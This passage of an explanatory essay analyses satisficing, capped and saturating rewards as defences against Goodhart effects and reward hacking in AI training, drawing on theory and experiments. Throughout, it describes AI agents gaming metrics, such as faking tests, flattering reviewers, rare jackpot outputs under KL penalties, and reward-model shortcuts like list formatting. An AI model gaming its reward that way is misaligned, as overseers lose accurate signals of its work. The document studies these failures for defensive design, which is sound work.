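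A commenter on the post gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and ten if she turns those down. As a satisficer she can't refuse nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse nine and take ten, for an average of nine. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

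Another commenter pointed out that a limit can apply in two places:

min(E[x], 9) or E[min(x, 9)]

Here x is the number of paperclips and E stands for the expected value. The first formula caps the average, so it gives the maximum score to a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. The second caps each outcome before averaging, so the same gamble is worth almost nothing. Under the second formula, Sally would have no reason to rewrite herself, since a tenth paperclip adds nothing. When another reader proposed moving the limit inside the utility function, Armstrong replied that the result is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology.

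A capped training reward usually has the second form, because the scorer caps each response's score before the algorithm averages over responses. Armstrong's argument about self-modification doesn't apply to it directly, but the certainty argument does.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested that an agent satisficing several goals would be safer, since maximising one might ruin another. Armstrong answered that the minimum rule reduces these to a single goal. Instead of requiring an expected value above N₁ for the first goal and above N₂ for the second, one can require that the expected value of min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) be above zero. The commenter accepted this but argued that each goal added to the minimum makes it harder to neglect the things people care about.

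*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) proves a related equivalence between satisficing and standard maximising problems for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Under one definition of "good enough" the agent keeps exploring its options for ever, and under another it explores only a finite number of times.

A threshold on expected value also doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. In the pink-car case, *Mild optimization* notes that a rule accepting any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success permits a modest plan, but also one with a 0.99999999 chance. A quantilizer instead picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is probably safe, but a hard search for the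 highest-scoring apple might find the rotten one.

Another option is to aim at a target instead of a minimum. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that try to make the expected value of a variable equal to a given number. Overshooting on average then counts against the agent, but an average of 10 still allows P = 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases and zero in the rest.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that a general limit on how strongly a system optimises would weaken its planning on every task, and rejects such a limit as unlikely to be worth the loss.

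### When pursuing one proxy is the best policy

Pushing a proxy to its limit can be the best policy. Suppose a designer has 10 units of effort to divide between two activities, and believes there is a 60 per cent chance that only the first matters and a 40 per cent chance that only the second does. If each unit of effort on the activity that matters is worth 1, putting all 10 into the first has an expected value of 6, while an even split has 5. Putting everything into the more probable activity remains best even if it is only slightly more probable.

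Splitting effort between the two activities is better, however, when the true value has diminishing returns. If value grows with the square root of effort, the best split is about 6.9 units for the first activity and 3.1 for the second. This gives an expected value of 2.28, compared with 1.90 for putting all the effort into the first. A designer may therefore want a saturating score even when nobody is gaming the metrics.

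*All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) considers an agent that knows its proxy differs from the true value, but not in which direction. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel in expectation and the agent does best by maximising the proxy alone. But designers usually know that some errors are more likely than their opposites. In Armstrong's example, a factory counts straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails, and everyone expects that maximising the count would be bad for nail production. The opposite error would mean that the factory's true goal was twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. An agent that takes this into account no longer maximises the proxy alone.

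A commenter objected that, without more structure, the agent would find a slightly different policy that gets an equally extreme proxy score and escapes the correction. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can't do much.

Another comment on the post shows how hard it is to know where to set a cap. Suppose the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y draw on a common pool of 20 units, so x + y can't exceed 20. At the start, x = 2 and y = 10, so the true value is 22. Raising x to 10 uses up the rest of the pool and raises the true value to 30. Raising x to 20 reduces y to zero and the true value to 20. The best cap on x is therefore 10, but if the pool held only 12 units, it would be 2. To set the cap, the designer would need to know the size of the pool, which the proxy doesn't measure.

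### Errors with heavy tails

The harm from extreme optimisation depends on how often the metric is wildly wrong. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as their size increases. Unlike the normal distribution, the distributions of incomes and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the measure M as the sum of the true goal G and an independent error, and examines G among the options with the highest M. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between M and G fades among the top options, but very slowly. When G lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, G rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off. With a heavy-tailed power-law error, G first rises and then falls back to its average among options chosen without looking at M.

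The fall happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. A poor option must have a larger error than a good one to reach a very high M, so when it does, it tends to overshoot by more. M and G are therefore negatively correlated among the options with the highest M.

A cap gives all options with M above the cap the same score. If the agent picks among them at random, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model gives the average G of its picks. The table uses the settings of their power-law example, in which G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error distribution has an exponent of 3.5, and the correlation between M and G over all options is above 0.99.

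| Cap on M | Average true value G |
|---|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 1.1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.52 |

The best of these caps lies just above the highest score that an option could earn on merit. With a cap ten per cent higher than that, the agent loses a tenth of the true value. A saturating function of M wouldn't help, because it preserves the ranking, so the agent would still pick the option with the largest M. The cap works only if the agent chooses at random among the tied options. If some other part of the score favours the options with large errors, the cap's advantage disappears.

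El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their results to derive a rough rule for how selective to be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent may do harm. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule doesn't always hold. In one of their examples, where the goal also had a power-law distribution, harm appeared only when selecting about one option in four million. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) builds on this work and argues that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can tell in advance where harm will begin, because the shape of the error's tail is unknown.

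### Rare jackpots and the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues apply the same idea to language models trained with a KL penalty. They model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the original model, a failure they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

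The policy behaves like the original model almost all the time and very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous reward. Suppose the original model's average reward is zero and a reward exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t³. Then the policy can achieve the same gain in average reward with less KL divergence from the original model if its rare rewards are more extreme. Producing rewards above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases raises the average by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Producing rewards above a million in one case in 100,000 also raises it by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

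Capping the reward for each answer limits how much the model can gain from one gamed answer, so it can gain more only by gaming more often. With a cap of 100, the model must reach the cap in at least 10 per cent of cases to raise the average reward by 10, and the KL divergence rises to about 1.06. Gamed answers that common are also easier for a developer to notice. The model will still game more often if the KL penalty is weak.

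The cap has to apply to each answer rather than to the average reward, for the same reason as in the paperclip example. Kwa and colleagues consider a designer who applies a bounded function to the average reward and keeps the KL penalty. A few answers with extremely high rewards can raise the average enough to bring the function close to its maximum. The policy then does best by staying as close as possible to the original model, so all near-optimal policies have a true utility of about zero.

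Changing the penalty is another remedy. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, suggests limiting how much more likely any action can become relative to the original model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, this rules out unlimited reward inflation at any fixed divergence.

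It's unclear how often the problem occurs in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. Using the best example in 1 per cent of answers would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Light tails also guarantee good results only if the error is independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is. A commenter on the forum post argued that developers would easily spot huge rewards during training. The researchers conceded that detection would be possible, though difficult, but worried about future training methods that are harder to observe.

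Bounding a reward can create an error when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips those profits to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

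## Can a weighted sum do whatever a nonlinear rule can?

In the effort example, all the nonlinear rules did better than the equal-weight sum, but a weighted sum with λ above 2/3 also kept the agent wholly honest. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) proves the general result for a single agent whose options the designer knows. If a rule that never penalises a higher metric can induce a behaviour, some weighted sum can too.

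### Effort, activities and features

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an agent has a budget B of effort and divides it among several activities, spending x_j on activity j. An evaluator can't see how the agent divides its effort and sees only features, which are measurements such as exam marks. Feature i depends on effort through

F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + …)

where α_ji is the contribution of one unit of activity j to feature i. The function f_i always rises and never gets steeper, so effort has constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent chooses the division of effort that scores highest.

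Their main example is a teacher who sees a student's test and homework marks. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. The teacher wants the student to put all their effort into studying.

The theorem covers monotone rules, under which raising the features never lowers the score and there is always some feature whose increase raises it. Read strictly, the second condition excludes the minimum, because when the two metrics are equal, raising only one doesn't raise the score. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) requires only that raising some group of features together raises the score. The minimum meets this looser condition, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument still works with it as long as the agent can raise every feature.

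### Why a weighted sum is enough

The proof depends on the least effort the agent needs to replace a unit of honest effort. Suppose a unit of studying adds 2 to both marks, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to one mark and a unit of copying adds 3 to the other. To match one unit of studying, the student needs 2/3 of a unit each of cheating and copying, or 4/3 units in total, so the swap wastes effort.

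If cheating and copying added 5 instead of 3, the student would need only 0.4 units of each to match one unit of studying, leaving 0.2 units to raise both marks further. The same swap would improve any plan that included some studying, so no monotone rule could get the student to study at all.

Kleinberg and Raghavan define κ as the least effort that can replace one unit of the desired activity. It can't exceed 1, because the activity can always replace itself. When κ is below 1, every monotone rule fails. When κ equals 1, they find suitable weights through linear programming duality. The dual of finding the least-effort substitute is to choose a weight for each feature so that a unit of the desired activity scores as high as possible while no activity scores more than 1 per unit. The two problems have the same optimal value, so when κ equals 1, the resulting weights give the desired activity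 1 point per unit and no other activity more. In the classroom example, equal weights of 0.5 earn the student 2 points per unit for studying and 1.5 for cheating.

The same approach works for a mixture of activities. The budget and the shapes of the functions f_i affect which weights are suitable, but not whether suitable weights exist.

Kleinberg and Raghavan count a rule as successful if the desired behaviour is one of the agent's best responses, even if others tie with it. Allowing ties matters most when the desired behaviour is a mixture of honest work and gaming. In the one-sided effort example, the equal-weight geometric mean gave the agent a single best response, with 7.5 units of honest work and 2.5 of gaming. A weighted sum makes that split a best response only at λ = 2/3, where every division of effort scores 10. Both rules count as equally successful under the theorem, although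 under the sum the agent would score just as well by putting all its effort into gaming.

### When the agent can game both metrics

Suppose the coding agent can flatter the reviewer as well as fake the tests. It spends h of its 10 units of effort on honest work, g on gaming P and k on gaming S:

P = h + ag  
S = h + bk  
true value = h

To replace one unit of honest work without lowering either metric, the agent needs 1/a units of gaming for P and 1/b units for S. Under the minimum, the swap pays if the total is less than 1, so the agent stays honest exactly when

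1/a + 1/b ≥ 1

Under the weighted sum, a unit of honest work adds (1 − λ) + λ = 1 to the score. A unit of gaming adds (1 − λ)a through P or λb through S. Neither is greater than 1 when

1 − 1/a ≤ λ ≤ 1/b

If b is below 1, the upper limit is 1. A suitable λ exists when 1 − 1/a is at most 1/b, which is a rearrangement of the condition for the minimum.

| a | b | 1/a + 1/b | Safe weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
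| 3 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2/3 only |
| 3 | 3 | 0.67 | none |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.93 | none |

With a = b = 3, no weighted sum works, because λ would have to be at least 2/3 to prevent gaming of P and at most 1/3 to prevent gaming of S. The minimum fails too, because the agent can spend 5 units of effort on each kind of gaming and get P = S = 15, compared with 10 for honest work. The designer then sees two high metrics, but the program is worthless. No other monotone rule would get any honest work from this agent, because the agent can always replace a unit of honest work with 2/3 of a unit of gaming and keep both metrics the same.

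With a = 3 and b = 1.2, both rules can succeed. Under the weighted sum with λ = 0.75, honest work scores 10, while putting all the effort into faking tests scores 7.5 and putting it all into flattery scores 9. Under the minimum, the best plan without honest work scores about 8.6. But the weight in the sum can now be too high as well as too low. At λ = 0.5 the agent scores 15 by faking tests, and at λ = 0.9 it scores 10.8 by flattering the reviewer.

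These conditions assume that each exploit raises only one metric. If a single exploit raises both by more than 1 per unit of effort, no monotone rule prevents gaming, however hard the metrics are to game separately.

### What the minimum saves the designer

In this model, the minimum removes the need to find the right weight, but it doesn't protect against any exploit that a well-chosen weighted sum couldn't. A weighted sum with λ = 0.75 is safe only while a is at most 4 and b is at most 1.33. If the agent finds an exploit that raises a from 3 to 5 while b stays at 1.2, it switches entirely to gaming under that sum. Under the minimum it stays honest, since 1/5 + 1/1.2 is about 1.03, which is above 1. A weight of 0.81 would also have kept it honest, but the designer would have had to anticipate the exploit to choose that weight. If a rises to 10, the minimum fails as well, and the true value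 falls straight from 10 to 0.

The minimum requires the designer to scale the metrics so that honest work raises both equally. Suppose a = 3 and b = 1.2 again, but the designer's scale overstates S by 20 per cent. P is now the lower metric when the agent is honest, so the agent spends about 0.6 units on faking tests. In the same example, the weighted sum with λ = 0.75 keeps the agent wholly honest even if the scale overstates S by two thirds or understates it by a third.

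Diminishing returns complicate the choice of weight. Suppose S is the square root of h + bk, while P is still h + ag. The safe weights are now between 0.927 and 0.969 for an agent with 10 units of effort, and between 0.976 and 0.990 for one with 100 units, so no weight suits both. The designer could solve this by squaring S before combining the metrics. The minimum also needs this correction, because an agent who spends 10 units of effort entirely on honest work has P = 10 but S = 3.16.

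Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how effort affects the features. They mention economic research that found linear contracts to be optimal even when an employer doesn't fully know a worker's costs. But as Alon and colleagues explain, a linear contract in that literature pays the worker a fixed share of the employer's reward. So a designer can't use this result to decide how to weight two metrics.

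*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) points out that designers of AI systems have an advantage over employers, because reward models have known, often differentiable architectures. A designer can therefore calculate how a small change in an answer would affect its reward. But a and b also depend on how easily the agent can produce such changes, which is harder to know in advance. The paper also argues that evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters as agents gain tools. Its proof assumes that the number of quality dimensions grows combinatorially with the number of tools, while evaluation effort grows at most linearly.

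### When agents or tasks differ

The theorem no longer holds when one rule has to work for agents with different abilities, or for one agent on different kinds of task. Suppose the tests are easy to fake on type A tasks, with a = 3 and b = 1.2, and the reviewer is easy to flatter on type B tasks, with a = 1.2 and b = 3. The safe weights are 0.67 to 0.83 for type A and 0.17 to 0.33 for type B, so no single weight works for both, but the minimum does because 1/a + 1/b is about 1.17 in both cases. The table gives the true value of the agent's output under each rule.

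| Rule | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sum, λ = 0.25 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, λ = 0.75 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal-weight geometric mean | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 |

The compromise weight of 0.5 is the worst choice, because the agent then games on both types of task. A designer who could tell the types apart could give each its own weight, but that isn't always possible or acceptable. Alon and colleagues have in mind teachers, who have a duty to their students to grade them all under the same scheme.

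In their first example, studying adds 4 to the test mark and p to the homework mark for one type of student, and cheating adds 9 to the homework mark. For the other type, studying adds p to the test mark and 4 to the homework mark, and cheating adds 9 to the test mark. At p = 6, equal weights deter cheating, because studying adds 10 to the total and cheating adds 9. At p = 4, they fail, because studying adds only 8. Reducing the weight on homework would deter the first type from cheating but make cheating on the test more attractive to the second. Using the minimum of the two marks still deters cheating at p = 4, because cheating raises one mark and takes effort away from the other.

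At p = 1, no monotone rule works. A student of the first type who cheats with half their effort gets 2 on the test and 5 on the homework, which beats the second type's honest marks of 1 and 4. To keep the first type honest, the rule must score their honest marks above the second type's. By the same reasoning, it must also score the second type's honest marks above the first's, and it can't do both. A weighted sum can succeed when p is at least 5 and the minimum when p is at least 4, while every monotone rule fails below 4.

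Alon and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. One agent can imitate another if, by gaming, it can match or beat the other's honest results on every metric. Imitation is circular when each agent in a loop can imitate the next and at least one can strictly beat the next on every metric. A suitable monotone rule exists exactly when the designer can choose honest plans for the agents that avoid such loops.

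Sometimes a nonlinear rule works where both a weighted sum and the minimum fail. In a two-agent version of another of their examples, the first agent can raise P by 2 through honest work or S by 5 through gaming. The second can raise S by 2 through honest work or P by 1 through gaming. A weighted sum would need λ to be at most 2/7 to keep the first agent honest and at least 1/3 to keep the second honest, so no λ works for both. The minimum leads both agents to game, because neither can raise both metrics honestly. A rule with pass marks keeps both honest by awarding 2 points if P reaches 2 and otherwise 1 point if S reaches 2. The first agent earns 2 points honestly, while the second can't get P to 2 and so earns 1 point honestly. The full rule adds a small bonus for further increases, which keeps it monotone. The example extends to any number of agents and metrics, with a nonlinear rule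 keeping every agent honest when no weighted sum can do so for more than one.

To design such a rule, the evaluator needs to know in detail what each agent can do. Finding the monotone rule that keeps the most agents honest is also NP-complete, even with two metrics, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Finding the best weighted sum of two metrics is easy, because each agent's safe weights form an interval and the evaluator only has to find where the most intervals overlap. Alon and colleagues also note that linear rules are closer to the grading schemes teachers already use.

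### Indivisible choices and noisy metrics

The theorem also assumes that the agent can divide its effort freely. Suppose instead that a coding agent has to choose one approach for each program. Honest work gives P = S = 10, faking the tests gives P = 30 and S = 0, and flattering the reviewer gives P = 0 and S = 30. Under any weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, honest work earns 10 and one of the two kinds of gaming earns at least 15, so the agent never chooses honest work. Under the minimum, honest work still earns 10, but both kinds of gaming earn 0.

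Here the minimum succeeds with a = b = 3, where every monotone rule failed before, because the agent can no longer fake the tests and flatter the reviewer in the same program. If it learns to do both in one program, it can again reach P = S = 15 and the minimum loses its advantage. As with pass-or-fail metrics, the designer also has to apply the minimum to each program rather than to averages. Otherwise, the agent can fake the tests in half of its programs and flatter the reviewer in the rest.

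Noise can make the weighted sum a better defence against gaming than the minimum. Suppose a = 3, b = 1.2 and effort is divisible, and that ten units of honest work give P and S independent values of 5 or 15, each with equal probability. The lower value is 5 three times out of four, so honest work scores 7.5 on average under the minimum. If gaming gives predictable results, it earns about 8.6, so the agent no longer prefers honesty. Under the weighted sum with λ = 0.75, honest work still averages 10, compared with 9 for flattery.

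Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the agent finds its best response. Their theorem identifies weights under which honest work scores highest, but a language model in training can get stuck at a lower score, as happened in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiments.

### Repeated scoring and several copies of a model

Honest work is easier to induce if its benefits last. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension by Harris and colleagues in which real improvements carry over to later rounds of evaluation but the effects of gaming disappear, which lets the evaluator induce a wider range of desirable behaviour. In the two-sided example with a = b = 3, suppose the agent maximises its total score over two rounds under an equal-weight sum. A unit of honest work in the first round adds 2 points in total, 1 in each round, while a unit of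 gaming adds 1.5 points once. The agent therefore works honestly in the first round and games in the second, because no later round follows.

A designer can also get around the theorem by rewarding several copies of the same model differently and combining their outputs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to language models that can't produce every combination of outputs. For a single model, a linear reward can still induce whatever any monotone reward can, but with several copies a designer can obtain combined outputs that no single reward would produce.

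In one of their examples, which corresponds to a = b = 5, the model can't do more gaming than honest work, and no monotone rule makes it wholly honest. But suppose the designer rewards one copy of the model for P alone and another for S alone, and each has 10 units of effort. Each copy spends 5 units on honest work and 5 on gaming its own metric. Keeping only what the two outputs have in common leaves the honest part. This applies a minimum to the components of the outputs instead of the scores, so the designer must be able to identify what the outputs share.

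Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also tried combining outputs from GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini in a toy task. The task was to produce a list of references with a particular balance of topics, using prompts that could name only broader topics. Combining lists gave balances that the designer couldn't get from a single prompt. The task tested the limits of prompting and did not give the models a metric to game.

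## What happened when language models were trained on saturating rewards?

A developer who wants a language model to be both helpful and harmless can train a reward model for each property and add their scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed making each score saturate before adding it. They take a response's score r, subtract the score r_ref of a reference response to the same prompt, and apply the log-sigmoid function:

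u = ln σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For two properties, the training reward is the sum of two such terms. Later experiments have compared this formula with other saturating and capped rewards, and the results were mixed.

### Why the sum stands for "good on both"

These reward models learn from pairs of responses, each labelled with the one a person preferred. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B). Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful, because adding 5 to the score of every response to that prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 3 may therefore be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Subtracting the reference score removes this ambiguity.

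Wang and colleagues define a response as good if a person would prefer it to the reference. The probability that a response is good is p = σ(r − r_ref). Training aims to make good responses more common without otherwise changing the model, so it should multiply each response's original probability by p^(1/β), where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the original probability by e^(u/β). The two factors are equal when u = ln p, which is the log-sigmoid formula.

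With two properties, the aim is a response that is good on both. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of this is p₁ × p₂, and

ln(p₁ × p₂) = ln p₁ + ln p₂

Adding the transformed rewards is therefore equivalent to multiplying two probabilities. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, inflating one reward can't raise the total without limit.

The independence assumption applies to a given prompt and response. Helpful responses can still be more harmful on average, but whether a judge finds a particular response helpful must not predict whether that judge finds it harmless. This assumption can fail. Suppose half of all readers find a medical answer helpful and half find it harmless. If the two judgements are independent, a quarter of readers find it both. If the readers who find it helpful are exactly those who see the danger in it, no reader finds it both. Separate reward models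 can't distinguish these cases, because each one learns about a single property.

### How the transformation changes the trade-off

Wang and colleagues give an example with a single property and two very good responses. People would prefer the first to the reference 99 per cent of the time and the second 99.9 per cent of the time. The raw scores are the logarithms of the odds, which are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on the log-sigmoid of the scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A person would hardly notice the difference between these responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can measure it reliably.

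In their example with two properties, one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each, while the other has 0.45 on the first property and 0.99 on the second. Summing the raw scores corresponds to multiplying the odds, which gives 81 for both the balanced response (9 × 9) and the lopsided one (about 0.82 × 99), so training leaves their relative probability unchanged. Summing the log-sigmoids corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and about 0.45, so training raises the balanced response's probability relative to the other by a factor of about 1.8.

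Unlike a sum of raw scores, the formula limits how much harm a model can offset with helpfulness. Suppose a response has a 0.5 probability of being helpful and a 0.5 probability of being harmless. Even if the model made it perfectly helpful, the total would fall once its probability of being harmless dropped below 0.25.

### Choosing a reference instead of a weight

The slope of the log-sigmoid reward at raw score r is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), which is the probability that the response isn't good. The slope is close to 1 when r is far below the reference score r_ref, 0.5 at the reference and about 0.12 two points above it.

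Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights and adjust the balance through the references. Each reference acts like a weight that changes with the model's performance. Suppose a response scores 2 for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With both references at 0, each transformed reward has a slope of 0.12. Lowering the helpfulness reference to −2 reduces the helpfulness slope to 0.018, so a further point of harmlessness adds over six times as much to the total reward as a further point of helpfulness. If the response scores −4 on both, the same change hardly matters, because the slopes are 0.88 for helpfulness and 0.98 for harmlessness.

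If the reference is too low, the reward flattens before the model has learned much. If it is too high, the log-sigmoid is almost straight over the scores the model can reach, so the total behaves like a plain sum. Wang and colleagues recommend using a good but achievable response as the reference. Their default is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. For harmlessness, they instead used variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is already harmless enough.

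When they combined the two properties in reinforcement learning, they set the helpfulness reference fairly high, at the 75th percentile, because the best weighted sum had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6. So the designer still has to tune the balance between the two properties.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

Wang and colleagues trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Helpfulness and harmlessness each had a reward model with 220 million parameters. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty. For comparison, they also trained on weighted sums of the raw scores, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best.

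They also used best-of-k sampling, which generates k responses from the starting model and outputs the one with the highest combined reward, with k up to 191. This requires no further training, so it shows whether a reward picks out better responses without the complications of reinforcement learning.

A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best weighted sum, both in best-of-k sampling and in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to balance in best-of-k sampling and at low KL divergence, where the model is still close to its starting point and there is little opportunity for gaming. The log-sigmoid sum more often produced responses with similar scores on the two measures, whereas the weighted sum often produced one high score and one low one.

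At high KL divergence, the gap grew because the model trained on the weighted sum exploited the reward models. It pushed its harmlessness scores very high, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep its helpfulness score up as well.

A saturating reward could look better only because it changes the model less. Wang and colleagues therefore compared models at similar KL divergences, which required a weaker KL penalty with the log-sigmoid. The advantage doesn't come only from changing the model less.

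In runs that trained for a single property, the researchers measured two shortcuts that raise the reward without improving the answer. One was formatting answers as lists, which the helpfulness reward model scored highly. The other was telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, which raised the harmlessness score. Both were much less common with the log-sigmoid. However, the researchers found the second shortcut by analysing responses from a model trained on raw scores, and this kind of search can miss shortcuts that only the log-sigmoid model uses.

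A larger model, T5-XXL, judged the combined experiments. The language model was never optimised against this judge, but the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. In the single-property runs, a version of PaLM 2 acted as a second judge and also favoured the log-sigmoid.

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of the formula separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to performance, as theory predicts, because subtracting the same number from every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than the raw reward. Omitting the reference amounts to using zero as the reference for every prompt, which may be far too low for some prompts and far too high for others.

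### Testing ceilings and curves

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, studied the shape of the reward function in more detail, using a single reward model and a KL penalty, so that saturation could affect training without changing the ranking. Fu and colleagues propose two principles. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the sigmoid itself instead of its logarithm:

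reward = σ(r − r_ref)

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. PAR averages it over several reference responses from the starting model, although one reference worked about as well as ten. The table compares PAR with the log-sigmoid.

| r − r_ref | Log-sigmoid | Marginal return | PAR | Marginal return |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
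| −6 | −6.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both functions level off above the reference. Below it, the log-sigmoid keeps falling without limit, whereas PAR levels off at zero.

Bounding the reward can also stabilise PPO training, apart from any effect on gaming. PPO trains a critic to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make those predictions harder to learn. Poor predictions lead to erratic updates of the model. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's errors were smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw rewards.

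They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on a general set of conversations and measured how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred its responses to those of the starting model. When they used the raw reward, it kept rising while this win rate fell. Capping the reward reduced the problem. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced it, lowering the reward but improving the win rate.

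Several sigmoid-like curves also worked, provided the researchers subtracted a reference score first. But one bounded curve failed, a steep sigmoid shifted three points to the right, 1/(1 + e^(−3(z − 3))), where z = r − r_ref. At the reference score (z = 0), its slope is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for PAR, so the model improved slowly at first. Its win rate later fell as it began to game the reward.

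The reward model's accuracy helps to explain this. Fu and colleagues found that its estimated preferences tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to z ≈ 1.4, and became less reliable above that. At z = 1.4, PAR already gives 80 per cent of its maximum reward, while the shifted curve gives less than 1 per cent. The shifted curve therefore puts nearly all of its incentive where the reward model is least reliable. A ceiling protects against gaming only if it is low enough, as with the caps in the effort example.

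### Win rates and the failure of the log-sigmoid

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods after one pass through the training data. The next table shows results for PAR, four of the other methods, the starting model and the raw reward. The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user instructions, and are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3 judged both.

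| Training reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| WARM (averages the weights of several reward models) | 60.7 | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward badly degraded the model. In a similar run on another dataset, a user asked the model to compare the prices of a Caribbean holiday and a trip to Las Vegas, and it wrote at length about beaches and resorts without comparing any prices.

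Clipping to a moving range did no better. It probably offered so little protection because its ceiling depends on the running mean, which rises with the model's rewards. Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum keeps the reward between 0 and 1 without flattening it near the top. Its win rate was close to PAR's, so the bound may account for much of the benefit. During a second pass through the data, though, the win rates under rescaling and WARM declined, while PAR's held up.

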